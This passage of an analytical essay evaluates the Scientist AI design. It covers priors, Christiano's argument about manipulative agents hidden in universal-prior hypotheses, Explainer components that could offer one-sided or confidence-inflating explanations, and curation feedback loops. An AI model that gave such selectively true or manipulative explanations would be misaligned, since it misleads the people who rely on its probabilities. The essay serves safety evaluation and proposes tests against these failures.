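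Before anyone trains a sampler, evaluators can test whether the judge rewards style by writing a plain and a vivid version of each theory, with exactly the same claims, and comparing the judge's scores. Any consistent gap is a reward for style, and a sampler that matched the posterior perfectly would reproduce it. Evaluators should also avoid using a similar judge to grade the finished system. In the story task, GPT-4 gave the GFlowNet's sentences the highest marks, which is reasonable for stories, but when grading theories, a judge that scores good stories higher would count a sampler's bias toward them as a success.

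### What a familiar idea costs in bits

Bengio and colleagues want a broad, neutral prior, such as one that favors causal models with short descriptions. In Bengio's 2024 proposal, each extra bit of description halves a model's prior probability. That rule doesn't use anyone's ratings or reading habits, but these can still affect the prior through the language used for the descriptions.

Fish also die when a storm mixes a lake and brings up low-oxygen water from the bottom, which is called turnover. In a language with a short code for turnover, the turnover theory might take 12 bits, and the poisoning theory, with its cover-up, might take 40. In a language with a short code for cover-ups, the lengths could be reversed. Switching between these languages would change the prior odds by a factor of 2^56, about 72 quadrillion, without any new information about the lake.

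It gets worse if the developer picks the language for its efficiency. An efficient code gives the shortest names to whatever comes up most often, and for a phrase with probability p the ideal length is about −log₂ p bits. Putting that length into the prior gives

2^(−L) = 2^(log₂ p) = p

which is the text probability again. A developer who measures description length with a language model, or with any code tuned to human writing, has not replaced the text prior. The two are the same number. Bengio's early observation that existing theories have short descriptions, because one can just cite the paper, points in the same direction: a well-known wrong theory gets the discount too.

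The standard reply is that a head start of this kind is fixed, while evidence keeps accumulating. Switching between two general-purpose languages can't change the length of any theory's description by more than the length of a program that translates between them. If the true theory makes each observation twice as probable as its rival does, each observation adds one bit of evidence, so 28 observations cancel a 28-bit head start. If it makes each observation only 1.1 times as probable, cancelling the head start takes about 200 observations.

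This is a good reply for questions with thousands of observations, such as how a disease spreads. It's much weaker for the lake's death, which happened only once. If nobody took oxygen readings that week, no later measurement can replace them, and the system may have only a handful of clues to overcome a lead of 28 bits. More data also can't help where two theories predict the same observations. The accuracy argument in the 2026 paper is about the limit of plentiful data and computing power, and it assumes that the data become informative about the true causes. The 2025 plan describes the choice of language as an important question and leaves it open.

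An evaluator could compute the posterior in two or three languages that experts find equally defensible. If the poisoning theory gets 8 percent in one and 12 percent in another, the choice of language hardly matters. But if it gets 2 percent in one and 90 percent in another, the data have not settled the question, and a single number from the system would mostly reflect which language someone chose.

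The likelihood has a related weakness, even when no judge is involved. The 2025 plan let the network estimate likelihoods itself, and the designers expected it to underestimate them for theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. They saw a benefit in this, since it explains why chemists use chemical theories instead of starting from quantum mechanics every time. But "poison kills fish" takes one step to work out, while the turnover theory involves wind, temperature and oxygen at several depths. A network short of computing power could underestimate the turnover theory's likelihood only because the theory is harder to check.

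### Starting from a pretrained model

The 2025 plan already included both routes that Bengio described to 80,000 Hours. The short-term route to a guardrail was to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses, and the long-term goal was to train a model from scratch. The 2026 paper keeps only training from scratch for the Predictor, but Bengio and colleagues would still welcome fine-tuning experiments as evidence on whether their training makes a model safer or more accurate.

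The starting point matters more when the pretrained model is also part of the target. If a network starts by giving the poisoning theory 71 percent, as in the newspaper example, and the target is 10 percent, enough training would erase the difference. But in FlowRL's target, the pretrained model's probability is a factor in the score, so no amount of training removes its influence. Hu and colleagues used the same language model as the sampler's starting point and as the source of its score.

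Real training stops early, however, so a fine-tuned network that has moved most of the way from 71 to 10 percent will still give an estimate that is too high. It will tend to do the same for every theory that people like to write about. A network that starts from random weights also makes errors, but it doesn't start with this bias.

The safety theorem gives a separate reason for starting from scratch. It bounds the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor by the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the initial share is tiny because a randomly initialized network is very unlikely to produce a coordinated harmful plan. A network that already imitates people well, including people with plans, comes from a very different distribution. That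 case would need a new argument, which looks harder to make.

Even if the AI is trained from scratch, human writing can still affect the target, because the developers could use a language model to measure description lengths, score how well theories fit, or choose which theories to consider. It would be worth asking them to list every use of a pretrained model in the pipeline and to say whether each one changes the target or only the speed of training.

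### Agents inside the hypotheses

A prior that wasn't learned from human writing may still be open to manipulation. The theoretical ideal behind description-length priors is the universal prior, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and penalizes them all for length by the same rule. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that some of the programs with the most weight might contain agents who shape the predictions on purpose. Mark Xu later explained the argument in more detail.

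The argument is roughly that a short program can simulate a world with simple laws of physics, and in some of those worlds intelligent life may evolve. The inhabitants could work out that someone, somewhere, uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then arrange an easily found part of their world to spell out the data this person has seen so far. A program that runs their world and reads off that part would fit all the past data, and the inhabitants would control what it predicts next.

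Only the length of such a program matters, however absurdly complicated it sounds. The ordinary explanation needs a long program too, because it has to specify our physics and then locate the data in our universe. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the laws of either world take 200 bits to specify, and that locating one laboratory's records in our universe takes another 100. Finding the agents' message in their world takes 20, plus 40 because the agents have to spread their efforts over many possible readers. The totals are 300 bits for the ordinary explanation and 260 for the agents' program, so the agents' program starts out about a trillion times more likely, and the past data can't reduce its lead. Nobody knows the real numbers, and slightly different ones would make the ordinary explanation win easily.

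If the argument is right, a sampler could match its posterior exactly and still pass on predictions that someone had chosen for their effect on the reader. That would be persuasion, even with no approval reward or human text involved.

Bengio and colleagues answer that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If an explanation involving such an agent came to dominate, they expect people would find it by asking the Predictor to explain the data. They also expect it to make the system more careful, since such a theory should predict the harm the agent will do, and the guardrail would then hold answers back. If the malicious process is instead hidden in the network's weights, it counts as a deviation from the posterior, which the loss penalizes and the safety theorem is meant to cover.

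The point about caution works if the agent is a character in the theory, like the worker at the lake. It works less well for Christiano's agents, who write the theory's predictions and would presumably predict that no harm will follow. Requiring future events to follow the same mechanisms as past ones, as Bengio and colleagues do, doesn't help much either, because an agent who waits for the right moment is following one mechanism throughout.

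The 2025 plan contained two other replies. One was that hidden instructions make a theory longer and so lower its prior. This doesn't address Christiano's case, in which the agents evolve from short laws and nobody has to add them to the theory. The other was that scheming takes computation that the network needs for its predictions. That is more convincing, because no real network could simulate a universe until life appears in it. For any system that someone might build soon, a prior copied from human text is a far more likely source of persuasive errors. But this protection exists only because the network falls short of its formal target, which allows theories written in code of any length. When the designers say that more computing power brings better answers, they assume that the target is sound.

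## Check whether the explanation shown reflects the probability

Suppose the lake system has a sound prior and its Predictor correctly gives the poisoning theory 10 percent. Users will want to know why, and Bengio and colleagues intend the system to be able to give an explanation with the number. Even when the number is right, that explanation can leave readers with a very different idea of how likely the theory is.

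### How the Explainer affects the number

In the 2026 design, the Predictor can answer a question directly, which the designers compare to human intuition. It can also answer with help from the Explainer, which proposes a few unobserved statements that bear on the question, sometimes arranged in a chain. The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is, randomly selects which to treat as true using those probabilities, and answers the question for that combination. The system repeats this several times and averages the answers. It can also show the user the proposed statements, which the designers call an explanation trace.

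Suppose the Explainer proposes that the dismissed worker bought pesticide that week. The Predictor assigns this a 20 percent probability. It gives the poisoning theory 40 percent if he did and 2.5 percent if he didn't, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10. If the Explainer instead proposes that the water near the bottom was low in oxygen, the Predictor might assign this 70 percent and give poisoning 4 percent if it was and 24 percent if it wasn't. The weighted average is again 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.10.

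The two averages agree because of the law of total probability:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Here y is the statement in question, x is whatever the question takes as given, and the sum runs over every way z of assigning true or false to the proposed statements. Each term is the probability that y is true and z is the correct assignment. Exactly one assignment is correct, so the terms add up to the probability of y no matter which statements the Explainer chose. Even if it proposed only sinister statements about the worker, exact averaging would leave the answer at 10 percent.

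This requires a Predictor whose probabilities fit together perfectly, and Bengio and colleagues expect that no trained network will quite manage it. If the network is too impressed by the pesticide story and gives poisoning 70 percent when the worker bought some, the first average rises to 16 percent. The second stays at 10. An evaluator can therefore ask the same question several times, supplying a different set of statements each time. If the answer moves, the choice of statements is influencing it, and an Explainer with a taste for good stories would push it toward them. (Sampling noise also moves the answer. With ten draws, the pesticide average would typically be off by about 5 points, so this test needs many more.)

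The evaluator should also check whether the probability came from the averaging. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues expected that the network's intuitive answers would often be more precise than its explainable ones and would remain mostly uninterpretable. If the system answers directly and generates an explanation separately, nothing ensures that the explanation reflects how the system produced the probability.

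### True statements that mislead

Readers don't average over the possible explanations. Someone who reads that the worker bought pesticide may take this as fact, although the Predictor assigned it a probability of only 20 percent. That reader would then reasonably put the poisoning theory at 40 percent. Printing each statement's probability beside it would largely prevent this.

An explanation can misrepresent the probability even when every statement in it is true. Suppose investigators know that fertilizer fed an algae bloom and want to know whether it came from one particular farm. They start at even odds and have ten independent facts to consider. Five point to the farm, such as a delivery of fertilizer that week, and each doubles the odds that the farm was the source. The other five, such as a dry ditch between the farm and the lake, each halve those odds. Together the ten facts multiply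 the odds by 2⁵/2⁵ = 1, so the correct answer is 50 percent. A reader who sees only the five that point to the farm multiplies the odds by 32 and arrives at a probability of 32/33, or about 97 percent.

An Explainer that picked five of the ten at random would pick those five once in 252 times. About 79 percent of the time, it would pick three from one side and two from the other, leaving the reader at 67 or 33 percent. So even an unbiased selection can mislead, though much less. Showing two considerations from each side would leave the reader at 50 percent.

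A reader who knew that the system always showed the favorable five would learn nothing from them, since it could have found five whether or not the farm was responsible. But most readers can't know how the system selects what it shows.

The designers deliberately hold the Explainer to a lower standard. *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, says it doesn't matter if the generator (the Explainer) sometimes produces misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator (the Predictor) evaluates them. The overview compares this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can use a powerful prover without trusting it.

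The comparison with proof checking works better for the probability than for the explanation. A valid proof stays valid whatever else is true, so the verifier doesn't need to consider what the prover left out. But evidence can be outweighed by other evidence, so a verifier that checked the five statements about the farm would correctly pass them all, and the reader would still end up at 97 percent. Fornasiere and colleagues list crafting narratives that fit "a single compelling story" among the abilities that the estimator lacks and a generator would supply. Such narratives are useful when someone is looking for hypotheses, but they are a risky way to report how well the evidence supports one.

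The guardrail doesn't yet check this either. Bengio and colleagues define it as comparing the risk of releasing a number with the risk of withholding it, without considering the accompanying text. Developers could extend it by having the Predictor estimate what a typical reader would believe after reading each candidate explanation, then showing the one that brings the reader's belief closest to the Predictor's own probability. The design would allow this, since the scaffold may use predicted consequences if its criteria are explicit and audited. How well the extension worked would depend on how accurately the Predictor estimated readers' beliefs.

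### What the Explainer is trained to do

Whether the Explainer tends to produce one-sided explanations depends on its own training. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues suggested a GFlowNet objective that would favor brief explanations that made the predicted probabilities less uncertain. They compared this to how a good argument can make people more confident in a statement.

One obvious measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the answer, which is 1 bit at 50 percent and falls toward zero as the answer approaches 0 or 100 percent. Suppose the network's answer depends only on the considerations in the explanation. An explanation that includes only the five favorable ones moves the answer to 97 percent, where the entropy is 0.2 bits, so it is rewarded for a reduction of 0.8 bits. Including only the five unfavorable ones gets the same reward, while including all ten leaves the answer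 at 50 percent and gets none. The reward therefore favors one-sided explanations, regardless of which side they take.

If explanations can move the network's probability more easily toward some theories than others, the reward will favor those theories after all. At 10 percent for poisoning, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A sound explanation might lower the probability to 5 percent and the entropy to 0.29 bits. A gripping account of the worker's grudge might wrongly raise the probability to 99 percent, which lowers the entropy to 0.08 bits. That reduction is more than twice as large, so it earns more reward. This would be a form of approval training with the network as the audience.

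Bengio and colleagues describe the network's immediate answers as prone to bias and vulnerable to the kind of psychological manipulation used in advertising and conspiracy theories. They wanted explanations to correct these weaknesses, but an Explainer rewarded for making the network confident could learn to exploit them instead. Nobody knows whether arguments that exploit the network's weaknesses would also work on people, though a network that learned largely from human writing may well share some human weaknesses.

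The designers probably didn't mean this. Elsewhere in the plan, they use "computational uncertainty" for the error that remains because the network has limited computing power. An Explainer rewarded for reducing that error would gain nothing from false confidence. But measuring the error directly requires knowing the exact posterior. The network's confidence is much easier to measure, so a developer may be tempted to use it instead.

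On questions with known answers, developers can use a better reward, the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Suppose poisoning was the cause in one of ten similar cases. A network that stays at 10 percent scores an average of −0.47 in base-2 logarithms, while one that a gripping account moves to 99 percent every time scores about −6. The plan compares its proposal to the work of Hu and colleagues, whose arithmetic chains had this protection because the score included the correct answer.

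The 2026 paper neither repeats the 2025 objective for the Explainer nor replaces it. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Explainer is trained, that it proposes relevant statements, and that it must include the truth of any claim someone is on record as making. The objective J, which has a single optimum, applies to the Predictor. The closest guidance is about tool use, where a learned component that chooses which tools to call should treat whatever improves J as success. The same rule would suit the Explainer, since it would reward statements that bring the Predictor closer to the posterior and give no credit for certainty itself.

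Until the designers adopt a rule like this, an evaluator has to ask for the Explainer's loss separately, because the ban on rewarding consequences is worded for the Predictor and its answers. A developer might train the Explainer on users' ratings of its explanations and argue that the ban doesn't apply, since exact averaging would leave every probability unchanged. The explanations could then become more convincing, as the arguments did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. In its article, LawZero compares the Explainer to a scientist proposing a theory and leaves the details to later posts. LawZero also explains there that it didn't model the Predictor on human scientists because they have allegiances and biases.

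### What the consistency penalty catches

The Predictor gives a probability to each statement in an explanation. Those probabilities feed into the final answer, and training adjusts them. Bengio and colleagues argue that if a plausible-looking explanation doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities must be inconsistent somewhere, and that J penalizes inconsistency.

This works well against conclusions that are stronger than their evidence supports. Suppose an explanation cites the pesticide purchase and concludes that poisoning is 60 percent likely. The Predictor assigns a 20 percent probability to the purchase having happened, and a 2.5 percent probability to poisoning if it didn't. Even if the purchase made poisoning certain, the probability of poisoning could be at most 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.025, or 22 percent. The 60 percent figure is inconsistent with the other two, so training would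 push the Predictor to change at least one of the three.

However, the one-sided explanation about the farm passes. The Predictor's probability already takes all ten considerations into account, so it stays at 50 percent when someone asks about the farm and cites the favorable five. All its probabilities are consistent and the penalty is zero. The reader ends up at 97 percent because they don't know the other five considerations, and J has no term for what readers know.

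Small errors can also compound along a chain of reasoning even when the probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each of which should get 85 percent given the steps before it, but the Predictor gives each one 95 percent. The whole chain then gets 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, instead of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent. In principle J penalizes this too, because its only optimum is the posterior. But nobody can calculate the posterior, so developers can only estimate the Predictor's distance from it, whereas they can check consistency directly. Bengio and colleagues claim only that a chain can't be plausible at every step and harmful in its conclusion "for free". They also acknowledge that the network may hold beliefs it can't put into words, which would never appear in an explanation.

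As a further safeguard in the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues would force explanations to have "internal coherence", which they measure by the probability that all the statements are true (their joint probability). Like posterior matching over whole theories, this lowers an explanation's score for each uncertain detail. Ten steps that are each 90 percent likely given the earlier ones would score 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, while the first three alone would score about 73 percent.

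People often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named this the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, a group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although their scenario included the suspension and so couldn't be more probable than the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

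Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999), in *The "Conjunction Fallacy" Revisited*, objected that many people in such experiments take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and that they make far fewer errors when asked how many cases out of a hundred. That is a fair defense of people's reasoning, and it suggests an interface should report frequencies. But it doesn't help a reader who finds a ten-step explanation of the dead fish plausible.

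Joint probability thus counteracts a known human error, but it is a poor reward if used alone. An Explainer could score nearly 100 percent by stating only something obvious, such as that the lake contains water. The measure also discourages caveats, because they lower the joint probability just as embellishments do. If the five considerations in favor of the farm are each 95 percent certain, their joint probability is 77 percent. Adding the five equally certain considerations against it lowers the figure to 60 percent, so the Explainer is rewarded for leaving them out.

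### Coherence and truth

When no measurement settles a question, developers may have to rely on how well the statements in an explanation fit together. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such coherence is a sign of truth. In *What Price Coherence?* (1994), Peter Klein and Ted Warfield described a detective who has good evidence that a suspect committed a murder, but also a witness who saw him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then learns that the suspect has an identical twin. Adding this belief makes her beliefs fit together much better, but a larger set of beliefs can't have a higher joint probability than the smaller set it contains. Klein and Warfield concluded that making beliefs more coherent doesn't in itself make them more likely to be true.

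Trenton Merricks replied in *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (1995) that we should look at the individual beliefs. The twin explains away the alibi, so the suspect's guilt becomes more probable even if the whole set doesn't. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied in *Believing More, Risking Less* (2002) that the comparison has to include the evidence that came with the new belief. Suppose a claim has a 20 percent probability, and then a witness who is four times as likely to assert a truth as a falsehood asserts it. Its probability rises to 50 percent. An independent and equally reliable witness then asserts a second claim, which is 90 percent likely if the first is true and 10 percent likely otherwise. The probability that both claims are true is now 72 percent, which is higher than the 50 percent probability of the first claim before the second witness spoke.

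Both replies depend on the detective having learned something, but an Explainer that proposes a twin has found no evidence of one. By the law of total probability, the proposal doesn't change the probability that the suspect is guilty, and the story with the twin is less probable than the story without it. So the replies apply to details that a record supports, but they don't weaken Klein and Warfield's argument about details that an Explainer adds to make a theory coherent.

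Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, proved a more general result about sets of statements from independent, equally reliable sources. Take two explanations with three statements each, both with a 10 percent chance of being entirely true. In the first, there is a 90 percent chance that exactly two statements are false. In the second, there is a 15 percent chance that exactly one is false and a 75 percent chance that all three are. One source vouches for each statement:

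| How much likelier a source is to assert a truth than a falsehood | First explanation entirely true | Second explanation entirely true |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 92% | 86% |
| 2 times | 31% | 37% |

With the better sources, each false statement makes the reports ten times less probable, so the first explanation has a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100), or 92 percent. With the worse sources, the order reverses. A coherence score calculated only from the probabilities of the statements ranks the two explanations the same way with both sets of sources, so it must be wrong for one of them. Bovens and Hartmann answered that coherence can rank some pairs of explanations but not all. In *On the Alleged Impossibility of Coherence*, Wouter Meijs and Igor Douven (2007) suggested several ways defenders of coherence could resist such results, such as questioning what the proofs hold fixed.

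The result counts against using mutual fit as a shortcut when the Predictor's probabilities are inexact. It doesn't count against the posterior itself, which accounts for the reliability of sources, or against the joint probability in the 2025 plan. That joint probability differs from coherence in the philosophers' sense and would be the right measure of truth if the Predictor's probabilities were exact.

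Olsson (2005) argued in *Against Coherence* that agreement between independent sources raises the probability of what they assert only if each source has some credibility of its own. Michael Huemer (2007) replied in *Weak Bayesian Coherentism* that this depends on an independence assumption that can be rejected, and derived a condition under which two sources with no individual credibility can still support each other. Agreement among the statements in an explanation trace is weaker evidence than agreement between either kind of source, because one Explainer proposed all the statements and one Predictor judged them all. If the Predictor overestimates the probability of revenge stories, it will overrate the grudge, the purchase and the cover-up together, and their agreement will reflect that single error.

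An evaluator can test how much a Predictor relies on mutual fit by putting the evidence in the question and then removing some of it. For example, the question might include a receipt for the pesticide and several statements about the worker's grudge. When the evaluator removes the receipt, the probability that the worker bought pesticide should fall roughly as far as the receipt's reliability warrants. If it hardly falls, the Predictor is basing that probability mostly on how well the purchase fits the rest of the story.

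## Check where people choose among the outputs

Even if a sampler matches a sound posterior and its explanations are fair, people can still end up with the wrong theory, because someone has to choose which one to test, publish or act on. A random choice among the samples would follow the posterior, but people pick the theory they like best, and its probability is only part of why they like it.

### Likely explanations and lovely ones

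The philosopher Peter Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, pointed out that "the best explanation" can mean either the likeliest one, which is most probably true, or the loveliest one, which would give the most understanding if it were true. For example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly true but explains almost nothing.

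Lipton thought scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, often successfully. He listed scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity among the features that make an explanation lovely, and noted that they also tend to accompany strong evidence. But he had no proof that loveliness is a reliable guide. He asked, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" and added that any other way of learning from experience faces a similar puzzle.

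The posterior already accounts for simplicity through the prior and for precision through the likelihood, so a reader who favors the simplest and most precise of several posterior samples counts both twice. For example, if precision has already raised a theory to even odds and the reader doubles those odds for the same reason, the reader treats a 50 percent theory as a 67 percent one.

People can prefer a simpler explanation to a more probable one. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, ran four experiments, some of which set simplicity against probability. The simpler explanation was the one with fewer causes. In simulated medical diagnoses, people did not accept the more complex explanation until the priors favored it by a factor of about four. At that rate, people would choose a one-cause theory with a 25 percent posterior over a two-cause rival with 75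 percent. Lombrozo concluded that people use simplicity to set their priors when they lack clear information about probability. This is a good reason to print the posterior beside each theory.

People's preference for simple explanations varies with causal structure, so a developer couldn't correct for it by subtracting a constant. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults each compared a simple and a complex explanation. They favored simplicity most when one cause could replace two in explaining two independent effects, and only modestly when there was a single effect to explain. With another causal structure, the preference reversed. The structure that produced the strongest preference is familiar from conspiracy theories, where a single hidden culprit accounts for the dead fish, the missing pesticide and the employer's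 silence.

Irrelevant details can also make an explanation more satisfying. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), which The New Atlantis summarizes, Weisberg and colleagues showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of which included neuroscience that was irrelevant to the logic. Experts and two groups of non-experts all preferred the good explanations. But the non-experts found explanations more satisfying when they included the neuroscience, especially when the explanations were bad.

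The result has held up, though brain images don't seem to add to it. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 students and again found that superfluous neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and circular explanations. Adding brain scans to the text made no further difference. Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, reviewed the evidence on brain images and found little support for the popular belief that they sway people. Length may also matter. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* reports that in a study of 322 people, longer explanations were more satisfying. These experiments measured satisfaction or judged quality, and people can find an explanation satisfying without believing it. But someone who has to choose one theory from a list may well choose the most satisfying.

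### Picking one theory from a list

In the lake example, heat, algae and poisoning have posteriors of 60, 30 and 10 percent. Suppose an official picks the poisoning theory whenever it appears among the samples. The chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent samples is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

| Samples shown | Chance that the official picks poisoning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
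| 20 | 88% |

The official's choice doesn't make poisoning any more probable. Across 100 lakes with these posteriors, an official who read ten samples each time would blame poisoning at about 65 and would be right about six or seven of those. An official who ignored the samples and always blamed heat would be right at 60.

A weaker preference distorts the result much less. If the official is three times as likely to pick a given poisoning sample as a given sample of any other theory, the chance of ending up with poisoning levels off at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25 percent, as the list grows. So the number of samples matters most when people always pick one particular theory if it appears.

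Interface designers can make this worse without meaning to. Twenty samples would typically include heat about twelve times and poisoning about twice. If a designer removes the duplicates to offer "diverse ideas", each of the three theories gets one line, and the reader can no longer see which one was sampled most often. The designer could easily print the counts, or the Predictor's probabilities, beside each theory.

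There can also be good reasons to pick an improbable theory. If people are still drinking the water and a cheap test could rule out poisoning, an official should order that test first, even if the probability of poisoning is only 10 percent. This becomes a problem if the official then believes the water was poisoned because that was the theory chosen for testing.

### Research ideas before and after the work

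Experiments on AI-written research ideas give some indication of how far an idea's appeal can differ from its worth. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas and reviewed them alongside a language model's, without knowing whether a person or the model had written each one. They judged the model's ideas more novel than the human experts' but slightly less feasible.

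The same team then had people carry out some of the ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, assigned 43 researchers at random to 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers then scored the results blind. All scores are out of 10:

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
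|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas, but ended up lower on every measure. Their scores fell by significantly more, but the final gap isn't statistically significant if each idea counts as one data point, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

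Scores given before the experiments hardly predicted scores given afterward. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was −0.32, though with 24 ideas that could easily be chance. Si and colleagues attributed much of this to what reviewers could see. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did, which is close to Lipton's definition of loveliness. Afterward they could look at the results, and they also noticed missing baselines and high computing costs.

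Some of the appeal came from plans that proved impractical. A reviewer praised one AI idea for its planned study with native speakers of several languages, but the researcher replaced the study with an automatic evaluation to save time and money. Six AI ideas had a human study replaced in this way, but excluding them did not change the findings.

The AI ideas had also been selected from a larger pool. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system wrote 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, while the human experts contributed one idea each. If the ranking favored surface qualities that reviewers like, part of the AI ideas' early lead came from selecting among so many candidates, as in the lake table. This is a guess, because Si and colleagues didn't vary the size of the pool, but it fits the advice in *How Is Automated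 Research Evaluated?* (2026) that such comparisons should report how many proposals a system generated and how it selected among them.

The study is evidence about the people choosing among the ideas, who were experts working in their own field. It did not involve a posterior sampler. The ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and all concerned ways of prompting language models.

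A much larger survey is more encouraging about experts. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had written from the puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Willingness to pursue a hypothesis was most strongly associated with its rated probability of being true (coefficient 0.31), followed by feasibility (0.13) and novelty (0.12). But the probability was the scientist's own estimate, and scientists gave higher estimates to hypotheses that resembled their own. They were also more willing to pursue those hypotheses after accounting for the ratings. The theories that persuade specialists may therefore be familiar rather than dramatic.

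Handing the choice to a language model doesn't obviously help. Bao and colleagues found that AI judges put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale and scored AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. In *HindSight* (2026), a test with 200 ideas, those that an AI judge rated more novel were less likely to match papers that researchers later published. (Matching later papers is a measure of what people went on to study, which is itself partly a matter of taste.)

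### When the choices become training data

The effect compounds if the chosen outputs go back into training. This already happens with images. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The enlarged images went into JourneyDB, a public dataset that developers can train on.

Suppose a developer does the same with theories. The sampler draws two theories about the lake, a reader picks poisoning whenever it appears, and the next sampler learns to imitate the picks. If poisoning makes up a share *p* of the samples now, its share in the next round is 1 − (1 − *p*)². Starting from 0.10, the share rises to 0.19, 0.34, 0.57, 0.81 and 0.97, so after five rounds the system almost always offers a theory that is probably false.

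Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their setup, the model produces K samples and a person picks one, choosing sample *x* with probability proportional to e^(*r*(*x*)), where the reward *r*(*x*) measures how much people like *x*. The next model fits the distribution of picks exactly. They also assume the reward has a ceiling and that the original model sometimes produces outputs at or near it.

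Under these assumptions, the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where Var is the variance across the model's outputs and r* is the ceiling. The rise stops only when the variance is zero, which means that people like everything the model produces equally well. If the original model gave the best-liked outputs a positive probability, later models converge to the original distribution restricted to those outputs. Probabilities that came from evidence survive only as proportions among equally popular theories.

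Ferbach and colleagues show that when K is very large, *t* rounds of picking and imitating give the same distribution as RLHF with penalty strength β = 1/*t*. We can therefore reuse the earlier lake figures, with readers' acceptance rates of 30, 40 and 90 percent as the rewards. Poisoning rises from 10 percent to 16 percent after one round, 65 percent after five and 97 percent after ten, even though every round trains the model only by imitation and never on a reward.

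Selection can skew outputs even when people don't mean to favor a particular kind. In an experiment with a generator of small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats, Ferbach and colleagues picked images according to how confidently a separate classifier could name them. The rule wasn't designed to favor any class, but some classes were easier to classify, and the mix grew steadily more uneven. Similarly, readers who only wanted clear theories could tilt a sampler toward whichever causes are easiest to write about clearly.

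Choosing the more probable theory also distorts the posterior. If readers always picked the more probable of two theories, the share of poisoning would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent in one round and to 0.01 percent in the next, while heat would soon approach 100 percent. The system would then be nearly certain that heat was the cause in lakes where that answer should be wrong four times in ten. Any consistent preference among samples, applied repeatedly, removes the uncertainty that posterior matching was supposed to keep.

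### Mixing in the original data

Developers can slow the drift by mixing picked outputs with data that nobody picked. If a share *f* of each round's data consists of readers' picks from pairs and the rest comes from the original posterior, poisoning settles where

*p* = (1 − *f*) × 0.1 + *f* × (2*p* − *p*²)

| Share of data that readers picked | Where poisoning settles |
|---|---|
| 25% | 14% |
| 50% | 32% |
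| 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% |

Ferbach and colleagues proved that with any mixture of original and picked data, the average of e^r stays above its original level, so the model never returns to where it started unless people like all its outputs equally. They also proved that the drift stays within a fixed bound if the picked share is below 1/K, where K is the number of outputs people choose among. That limit is half of the data for two outputs and a tenth for ten, so the guarantee requires much more original data when people choose from longer lists.

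In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) relaxed some of the earlier assumptions by letting people's preferences drift toward whatever the model shows them. When they retrained an image generator only on picked outputs, starting with a preference for airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When they started with a preference for cats, the model moved toward cats instead. When 90 percent of the training images in each round were real, the classes stayed roughly equal in both cases.

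Wei and colleagues also proved that, with enough original data, the process reaches a single stable outcome wherever it starts. Their condition is extremely strict: with the experiment's settings, it allows only about one picked sample in ten billion. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the stability they observed with 10 percent picked samples.

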